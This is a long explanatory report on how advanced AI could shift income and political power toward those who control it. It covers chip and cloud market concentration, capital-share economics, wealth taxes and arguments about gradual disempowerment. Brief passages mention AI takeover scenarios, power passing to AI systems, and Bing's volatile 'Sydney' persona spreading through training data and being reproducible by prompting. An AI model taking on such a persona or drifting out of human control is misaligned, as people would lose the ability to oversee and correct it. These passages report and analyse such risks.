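# How advanced AI could shift economic and political power toward those who control it

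## What controlling a capable AI model means, and what power is at stake

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies aim to build systems that do most or all human work better and more cheaply than people do. Economists, political theorists and AI researchers disagree about how that would change the distribution of income and power. Most adults work for pay or depend on someone who does, and employers, armies and governments have had to take them into account because nothing could replace their work. If machines can do most work, it becomes an open question again who decides what gets done and who gets the income from it.

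*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts world spending on human labour at roughly $50 trillion a year, about half of world output. It is much less clear how soon machines could take over that work. The profile cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked instead when machines would have taken over all occupations, the same group gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are similar, so the gap of about seventy years is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

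### Power and control

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that one party to a social relationship gets its way even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this into an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it wants, "including over the resistance of others". Power concentration is then a shift of that ability from many people to few. Power in this sense is distinct from income, so a population could live comfortably on payments from a ruler it had no means of removing and still be powerless.

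Economic power is the ability to buy what one wants or withhold what others need, while political power is the ability to set rules that bind everyone and enforce them by force. Stead and Hobbs add military power and epistemic power, which is control over what people know and believe. Much of the debate is about whether economic power can be converted into political power. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a firm that dominates its market can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to, and that this influence then helps it stay dominant.

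Stead and Hobbs call a shift in power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A company that grew very rich from AI but still lost court cases and elections would meet only the first condition.

Who the few would be depends on the argument. Some arguments concern owners of capital in general, where capital means everything productive other than human labour, such as machines, chips, software and AI models. A retired teacher with a pension fund belongs to this group but has no say in what any AI system does. Other arguments concern controllers, meaning the people, companies or governments that can decide what to train a capable AI system to do, who may use it, and for what. Governments are a separate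 case because they can tax, legislate and seize property even if they own no chips.

A company can control an AI model without owning the computers it runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project by the research group Epoch AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic decide what their models learn to do and who gets to use them. Governments can put pressure on both the cloud companies and the developers. When Anthropic sought limits on military use of its model, it ended up in a dispute with the US Department of War that Stead and Hobbs describe as a warning shot.

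A person or group controls an AI system in this sense only if it does what they want. AI systems that pursue their own aims pose a different danger, which a separate literature on misalignment and AI takeover covers. 80,000 Hours treats the two dangers separately but acknowledges that the line between them is blurry and that many scenarios would involve some of both.

### The layers of the industry

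An AI product rests on a stack of other products, and different companies hold different parts of it.

Chips are at the bottom, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those used for AI. Stead and Hobbs put its share of the market at 83% by value in early 2026. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Other companies manufacture the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

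Akimitsu compares these markets on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. To compute it, square each firm's market share, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Market | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
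| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | top three firms together, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate has been looking for concentration in the wrong place, since models are the least concentrated layer and the inputs to chips are the most concentrated. The index supports this, but control over those inputs gives a firm such as ASML only the power to refuse supply. It can stop others from building AI systems, but it cannot decide what those systems do once they exist. States hold similar chokepoints. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. It began requiring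 licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

The data centres that house these chips have few owners, most of them American. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate because it would leave almost nothing for Meta and Oracle.) *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and *US dominates world's largest AI data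 centers* (Liang, 2026) finds only three Chinese sites among the sixty largest.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five of the main developers each used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest goes to work such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

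The leading developers can also use stronger models than the ones they sell. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them, and expects access to the best capabilities to narrow if they become more dangerous or the market becomes less competitive.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computers can run the model and train it further. By publishing them, the developer gives up most of its control. It chose the original training, but it can no longer decide in practice who uses the model or for what. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. Akimitsu reports that their open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software developers to many competing models, while models from US developers drew 33%.

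That figure and the low index for model use in the table should be read with care, because OpenRouter is a single platform and people who use a company's own chatbot don't go through it. OpenAI alone serves around a billion users. The market for models is probably more concentrated than the index suggests, though nobody has a full count of usage to show by how much. Akimitsu also measures concentration by country and finds it higher, because nearly all of the many competing firms are American or Chinese. Grouped by their developers' nationality, frontier models score about 5,500 in a provisional figure for 2026, up from about 3,000 in 2023.

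The last layer is applications, the products through which people use a model, such as chatbots, coding assistants and the summaries above search results. Thousands of companies build applications on models they don't own, and the large developers also build their own. Some companies now operate at nearly every layer. Google designs its own AI chips, trains frontier models and puts them into its search engine. Epoch AI estimates that it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Nvidia is expanding beyond chips. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing.

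### How widely power is spread today

Any concentration of power through AI would start from a world that 80,000 Hours describes as already very unequal. It reports that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no single actor is close to dominating the world. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%.

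The claim about countries is slightly too strong. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts, puts American output at $32.64 trillion, or 25.5% of a world total of about $128 trillion, and China's at $21.55 trillion, or about 17%. These figures use market exchange rates, so a strong dollar raises the American share even if Americans produce no more. It is still fair to describe the American share as about a quarter.

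The claim about companies holds by a wide margin. In 2026, Amazon displaced Walmart at the top of the Fortune list of the world's largest companies by revenue. *亚马逊登顶世界500强，终结沃尔玛连续12年领跑纪录* (乐, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, puts Amazon's revenue at $717 billion in 2025 and Walmart's at $713.2 billion in its latest financial year. Each figure equals roughly 0.6% of world output. Even this overstates the companies' share, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, whereas world output counts only the value that each producer adds.

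Nvidia could move this baseline within a couple of years. Four quarters like its latest would bring in about $463 billion, equal to 0.36% of world output, and it keeps around 75 cents of each dollar after the direct cost of its products, far more than a retailer does. To reach 1%, it would need revenue of about $320 billion a quarter, which would take about eighteen months if its sales went on doubling every year. Few companies of any size have kept up that pace for long, and a company with revenue equal to 1% of world output would still be a small part of the world economy.

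### The positions and the questions that divide them

Three more terms are needed to state the dispute. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital, so one rises as the other falls. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before any reading has changed.

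Some argue that once machines can replace people at most tasks, income will pass from workers to whoever owns the machines. Others argue that political power will follow. They expect this to happen either gradually, as governments come to live on revenue from AI and stop needing their citizens' work, or suddenly, if a small group uses an AI workforce to take control without the many helpers it would once have needed. Some economists disagree with both views and expect rival developers and open-weight models to push prices down until most of the gain reaches the people who use AI. Others expect people to keep the tasks that AI cannot do, such as those that rely on tacit knowledge, and expect those tasks to pay better as everything around them gets cheaper.

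These positions part on four questions:

- Can AI acquire tacit knowledge? If it cannot, people keep something to sell, and the argument about income loses much of its force.
- Is income already moving away from workers? A falling labour share would not prove that AI is the cause, but a steady one would count against the view that the shift has begun.
- Can one developer or country pull far ahead of the rest? The case for competition fails if one can, and a sudden seizure of power becomes much easier. The argument about income does not depend on the answer, since owners of capital as a group could gain at workers' expense even while they competed fiercely with one another.
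- Can governments and the public restrain those who control AI? Taxes could spread the income however few people earned it. But a government strong enough to restrain every company might itself be the actor that needs restraining.

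## The argument that income will move from workers to owners of capital

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt the process. He reasoned that rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people do and earn higher returns on their savings. Many economists rejected this as an account of the past. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel reject it too, but they think AI could make it true. They argue that once machines can fully replace workers, nearly all income will go to owners of capital, and ownership will grow ever more concentrated unless governments tax capital heavily.

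### Why more capital has so far meant higher wages

Tools and workers depend on each other. A carpenter with two hands gets little out of a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less and each pair of hands becomes more valuable. When rich people invest more, they push down the return on everybody's capital, including their own, and push up wages. Trammell and Patel compare these investors to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises. The owners end up with less income than they started with, and the people who drink the water benefit.

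How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity *s* is constant and competition pays workers and owners what they add to output, income divides according to a simple rule:

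capital share ÷ labour share = c × (K/L)^((s−1)/s)

Here K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. When capital per worker rises, capital's share falls if s is below 1, because the exponent is negative, and grows if s is above 1, because the exponent is positive.

Suppose capital starts with one third of national income, and capital per worker then grows tenfold while technology stays the same.

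| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Wage per worker | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 5% | 2.0 times as high | 0.2 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 2 | about 61% | 1.7 times as high | 5.4 times as high |

In the first row, which is the desert, the owners hold ten times as much capital as before and together earn a fifth as much. In the last row, owners do far better than workers, but wages still rise by about 70%. A falling labour share can therefore mean either that workers become poorer or that they gain less than owners do.

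Trammell and Patel have good evidence that the past looked more like the first row than the last. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also point out that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the scarce input.

### What full automation would change

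A robot that can do everything a worker does needs nobody to operate it, so an extra robot stays useful however many there already are. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour then rises above 1, and investment by the rich starts to raise capital's share of income instead of lowering it. With an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold rise in capital per worker would take that share to about 94%. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed several strands of growth theory and found that full automation of production robustly lowers the labour share.

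Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines are abundant and can make every good or a close substitute for it. Some people might still hold jobs, and might even earn high wages, but their work would no longer be necessary for production.

Who gets the income then depends on who owns the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

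But people do not hold the same mix of assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house does not help make chips or robots. The capital that AI would make more productive belongs mostly to firms, whose ownership is much more unequal than that of housing. The wealthiest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded stock and the bottom half hold 1%. The Gini coefficient for stock ownership is over 0.9.

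Inequality could settle at that level if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, but Trammell and Patel expect neither. Suppose two heirs start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests nine tenths of the return and the other reinvests half. Their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year, and after a century the first fortune is about 42 times as large as the second. Today, heirs who spend their fortunes can go back to work, and other people's saving raises the wages they can earn. Without valuable work to go back to, their families would probably never recover.

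The gap would widen further because small investors would earn lower returns. Fast-growing young companies are usually private, and small investors can't easily buy into them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They link the rise to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. New founders currently change who is richest by building fortunes from nothing, but that would stop once AI systems, which somebody already owns, start the new companies.

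Trammell has since become less worried about access to private firms. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he said that private firms made up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding the smallest, and that he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public before long. If they do, the argument that inequality will keep widening rests mainly on unequal saving, which would be enough by itself to widen inequality, but more slowly.

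The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods could quickly make their many workers more productive. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and each country's income depends on how much capital it already has. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only around 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

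### How the labour share could vanish while wages hold up

Workers might keep their wages even as their share of income fell to almost nothing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with the knowledge to do every kind of work with computers, given enough computing power. He calls this knowledge artificial general intelligence (AGI). Computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

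Restrepo, an economist at Yale, distinguishes work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work such as crafts and hospitality. Computers eventually take on all the essential work, because a fixed number of people doing any part of it alone would hold back everything else. In the simplest version, where all work is essential, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

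where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate the whole workforce, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker is worth the computing power that she frees for other uses. Workers together earn A × H, and this amount stays the same however large Q becomes. Their share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). When Q equals H they get half of all income, and when Q is 99 times H they get 1%, at the same wage. People who keep supplementary jobs face the same ceiling, since an employer would replace anyone who charged more than the computing power needed to do their job.

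Restrepo's numbers imply that this shift would require far more computing power than exists today. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains, even at the lower estimate, perform nearly 10^26. With a hundred times as much computing power as he cites, almost all income would still go to workers. But this assumes that replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs. If AI systems can do the same work with far less, the labour share would start to fall much sooner.

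Restrepo also shows that, in his model, wages as a whole cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. If some workers set up a zone without AI and produced there exactly as they did before, they would earn their old wages. If wages outside the zone were lower, moving workers into it would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its workers efficiently.

This guarantee applies to workers' total income, not to each worker's. If better software suddenly makes a trade automatable, workers in that trade take an abrupt pay cut. In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find the gain to workers "much less assured" for other reasons too. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all, whereas today's workers start from partial automation and could lose from the remaining automation. The zone would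 also need scarce inputs such as minerals, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AI to expand the supply of energy and land. Thompson and his coauthors also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power that workers no longer receive what they contribute.

### Would people still pay for human work?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that human work would lose its value. In his article *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. The rest moved into jobs nobody had imagined, including his own and Patel's. He also thinks people will still want human performers, artists and partners, however good the machines become.

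Agriculture is a weaker precedent than it looks, because earlier machines always needed people somewhere in their supply chain. Trammell told Patel that if one counts the work behind every component, capital earns only about half of the value of American computers and electronics. A good made without human work at any stage, from mining to sale, would be new.

Buyers' preference for people is a more serious problem for the argument. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell concedes that it is "too quick" to infer that robots will out-earn workers just because they can do the same things and outnumber them. Concertgoers, for example, pay partly for a human performer. If buyers soon have all the machine-made goods they want, the prices of those goods could fall faster than the quantities rise. Spending would then shift to whatever only people can supply, and capital's share of income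 would fall. Trammell now calls the effect of full automation on the overall capital share "ambiguous".

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where human involvement is part of what customers value. He has some experimental evidence for this preference. Participants in one study offered much more for a single art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. But when the researchers told them that there were 500 copies, their offers for the human-made print fell sharply. This suggests that they were paying partly for exclusivity, which would be hard to sustain for work that people do on a large scale.

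Trammell still expects the labour share to fall, though he says it could go either way. His first reason is that machines will produce things nobody has thought of yet. New products have absorbed people's extra money before. A medieval Mongolian might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but singers still receive a tiny share of it. His second reason is that some rich people never seem to have enough capital. They save the most, so they end up with most of the wealth, and eventually their preferences decide what the economy produces. The second reason is stronger because it would hold even if almost everyone preferred human services.

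### How far could capital's share rise?

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes a different part of the argument. His *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) notes that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor well below 1. Trammell and Patel agree, and use such estimates against Piketty. Their disagreement with Albrecht is smaller than it appears, because studies of machines that need operators cannot show what will happen with machines that don't, and Albrecht himself finds it plausible that AI will push the elasticity above 1.

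His better objection is that capital's share can rise without approaching 100%. People invest only if the return covers the wear on their machines plus some reward for waiting. Once the return falls to that level, the capital stock stops growing relative to labour, and capital's share stops rising.

The earlier example with an elasticity of 2 shows how soon this could happen. Suppose that the capital stock is worth three years of output and loses 5% of its value each year, and that savers require a 3% return after that loss. Capital initially earns about 11% a year. Its return falls to the required 8% once capital per worker has roughly tripled. Capital per worker then stops growing, with the capital share at about 46%.

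AI hardware could need a much higher return to justify further investment. Albrecht suggests that it may lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, so it would have to earn about 33% a year. Progress in AI makes machines better substitutes for workers, but it also makes existing machines obsolete faster.

One reply is that chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more for the same money, which also means that each dollar of saving buys more capital than it did the year before. The capital stock could therefore keep growing despite rapid obsolescence as long as chips keep improving, but they may not. Neil Thompson and his co-authors report that the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but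 Thompson's team expects them to reach the same physical limits.

Albrecht may well be right that capital's share of income would not reach 100%, but this matters less for inequality than he implies. He accepts that capital could receive 70% of income, about twice its usual share, and a quarter of Americans own no wealth. He also goes too far when he says that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In Restrepo's model, machines can replace people in all work, yet wages stay positive because computing power is scarce.

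### Would ownership still count?

Ben Thompson asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots could supply everyone with everything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Dos Capital* that someone with no wages and no capital can't buy even very cheap food, and so depends on redistribution or charity. He adds that in such a rich world a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable. He doesn't mind other people owning galaxies as long as he can live well and safely, but he worries that great wealth turns into power over everyone else.

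Ben Thompson also finds it odd to imagine machines this powerful under the property laws of 2025. Mowshowitz goes further, listing assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: that humans, rather than AI systems, will still own most capital, that they will still be able to control it, and that the law will protect property at any scale. He says the conclusion is "basic math" if all of these assumptions hold, but he doubts that they would.

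Much of his doubt concerns AI systems that no longer obey people, which is a separate danger, but the point about property also applies to obedient machines. Legal title to a robot factory has value only if a state is willing to enforce it. If a government, or whoever commands an AI-run security force, took the factory, the owner would lose that wealth. The seizure would not help people who owned no capital. It would benefit those able to seize capital, who might not be the people who held it when full automation arrived.

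### Owners of capital and controllers of models

Trammell and Patel's argument does not depend on frontier AI companies profiting from their models. They note that most of the profit from a new technology has usually gone to the owners of whatever people use alongside it. Even if competition drove the price of AI models close to cost, the owners of robots, chips and power stations could still collect the income that workers now earn.

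The owners of capital are also a large group with no common plan. The wealthiest 1% of American households alone number more than a million. Unequal saving could reduce the number of owners over several generations, but a few people could gain control of the most capable models much sooner.

A few people could also control an AI company that many people own. Trammell told Patel that one AI developer could be far ahead of its rivals and still be a public company with widely distributed shares. Its profits would reach many people, while a few executives, or a government able to give them orders, would decide how to use its models. A rising capital share would therefore be good evidence that owners were gaining at workers' expense, but weak evidence that anyone was gaining control over AI.

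### A global tax on capital, and its difficulties

Trammell and Patel adopt Piketty's remedy, a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They think full automation would make redistribution easier in some ways. Governments would no longer need to reward hard work by letting people keep high incomes, and the public tends to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than a general tax on capital would.

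The tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today. In Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen quotes Tom Holden's point that a capital tax currently makes the economy smaller than it would otherwise be, but would lower the growth rate itself if capital were the only input. Suppose owners earn 20% a year and reinvest four fifths of it, so the economy grows by 16%. If a tax takes a quarter of their return and the recipients spend the money, growth falls to 12%. After twenty years the economy is half the size it would have been. Trammell and Patel accept this slower growth. An economy growing at 12% would still grow far faster than any large economy does now.

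A flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would avoid much of the damage because it doesn't penalize saving. But the same few people would still own the machines, and Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership because they think it brings power. Taxes on land and minerals wouldn't discourage production either, but they can't raise more than those resources earn.

Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers while wages still matter. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. If saving responds this strongly, workers lose more in wages than the tax raises, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue. Mowshowitz replies that redistribution can obviously reduce inequality, which is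 true, but Albrecht is concerned with how much workers have to live on. Albrecht's objection weakens as wages become less important. A tax that would be harmful early in the transition could therefore be right at the end, and governments would have to judge when to introduce it.

Capital can also move abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts invested in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new money into the other country, it takes about a decade for that country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax. At a return of 100%, it takes a year at most. Factories that need no workers could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

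Tax havens are weak today because their populations are small. In 2010 the United States forced Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that failed to report American clients. But a haven that attracted enough self-sufficient capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. So countries that wanted to tax capital would have to agree on the tax before any haven grew that strong.

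Governments could instead give people capital directly. Trammell suggests that a government could raise money through a broad tax, buy shares and hand them out. Imas sees a political advantage in this, because shareholders have property rights, while people who live on a monthly payment depend on whoever holds office. But it is hard to know which companies to buy. Trammell recommends that countries outside the AI supply chain invest in it soon, through national funds or subsidies to their citizens. Trammell and Patel also consider letting the state own all capital and share out the income, but one government would then control the whole economy.

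A recent vote in California shows some of the political obstacles. Kaplow (2026), in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, describes a measure that would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies. Opponents warned that it would drive the rich out of the state. Voters rejected it in November 2026. They also approved a measure that makes such taxes much harder to pass, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

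Opposing California's wealth tax was cheap for the people it threatened. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Billionaires spent $378 million, about what the tax would have taken from one person with $7.6 billion in taxable wealth. However, a tax in one state is easy to attack because billionaires can avoid it by moving, and voters might choose differently if they had lost their wages.

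## The argument that governments will stop depending on their citizens

Taxes on capital could replace lost wages only if governments still had reason to do what voters want, and some researchers expect AI to weaken that reason. Governments depend on workers to produce taxable income, and on officials, police officers and soldiers to carry out decisions. If enough of these people stop cooperating, the government can't function. If AI took over their work, elections could continue, but people whom the winners ignored would have little to bargain with besides their votes.

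*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that relying on their people pushed rulers to build more responsive institutions. States that needed skilled workers had reason to open schools, and states that needed motivated mass armies had reason to extend political rights. Even dictators have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people could refuse orders.

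### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare income from AI to income from oil. They think large organizations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and can threaten the organizations' hold on power. A government that relies on income tax collects more when its people earn more, so good schools and honest courts partly pay for themselves.

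A rentier state gets its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. An oil field yields the same revenue whether or not most of the population can read, so the rulers gain little by teaching them. Many countries rich in resources have grown slowly and been governed badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to give governments everywhere the incentives of an oil state. Governments would collect less tax from wages and rely instead on revenue from AI companies and the firms around them.

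One proposed sign that governments are becoming less dependent on their citizens is a growing reliance on AI for revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The closer other governments come to relying on AI as these two rely on oil, the further the shift has gone.

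Drago and Laine think AI would reduce governments' dependence on their citizens more than oil does. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies. It wouldn't help much if people kept some jobs. Parents may always want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them either.

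The comparison with oil states is weakest on where the government's money comes from. An oil field stays valuable with little further effort, but an AI developer has to keep spending on research and chips or a rival will overtake it. If competition keeps developers' profits low, a government would have to rely instead on taxes from the owners of chips, robots and power stations. The analogy would still hold, but the taxpayers would be a much larger and more scattered group.

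One response to Drago and Laine is that AI will make everyone so rich that power hardly matters. They accept that abundance would reduce the harm, but they doubt that people with no power could count on keeping their comforts, since greed and rivalry between states persist at any level of wealth. They borrow an example from the political scientist MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with chariots could dominate Bronze Age battlefields. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely once rulers needed those armies. Today the strongest states tend to have free and educated populations, and Drago and Laine fear that AI will end this connection. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a similar breakdown of democratic institutions but calls it a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but bad enough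 to prepare for.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. AI would remove this dependence, which would make deliberate steering harder. This could happen without anyone planning it, as long as companies, officials and consumers choose AI whenever it does a job better or more cheaply.

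Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms that insist on human approval, and investors move their money to the firms that rely on AI. Expectations speed this up because students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which leaves people less able to compete and makes the machines more necessary. As wages fall, so does household spending, which now makes up around 70% of American output. Businesses then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

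The cultural loop is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume much of the world's text and video would weaken this check. Their output also ends up in the data used to train later models. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and later models learned from both. The harm was small, but the persona spread without anyone deciding that it should. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can now produce Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies.

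Governments face pressure to automate their armies and administration because rival states may gain an advantage by doing so. Each step in this automation makes a government less reliant on its citizens' taxes and service. Better surveillance also makes protests easier to predict and prevent, so citizens have less power to resist further automation. If AI systems come to draft and interpret most laws, people may need AI even to find out what their rights are.

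These loops also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and replace more workers. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, household spending recovers, but people then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they see. Giving voters more direct control of the government would help limit that power, but it would also make policy more vulnerable to whatever was shaping voters' opinions.

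Drago and Laine mostly expect people to remain in charge of AI, at least for a while, so their argument is about power concentration. Much of *Gradual Disempowerment* is about the possibility that power passes to AI systems instead. Kulveit and colleagues note that debate usually focuses on AI giving power to a small group of people. But a minister or chief executive could go on signing decisions without being able to judge the advice behind them. Even if each system followed its instructions faithfully, an executive who overruled it would lose business to competitors who followed their systems' advice. In that outcome, the controllers lose influence along with everyone else. What Kulveit and colleagues say about taxes and security forces, however, applies equally if a few people stay firmly in control.

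This argument is about incentives, and it leaves out most of what could interrupt the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the account makes the problem worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organize. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI alone to cause serious social conflict, which could redirect or even reverse AI's spread.

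Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but reply that countries that held back to protect human influence might fall behind countries that didn't. Jedlička is right that it's implausible people would lose their influence without a fight. But they could lose that fight, and workers are in a much better position to win while a strike still hurts their employers.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

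*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, which starts from the assumption that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep. A dictator's winning coalition might be a few thousand officers, officials and relatives, while a democratic leader's is a large share of the voters, often close to half.

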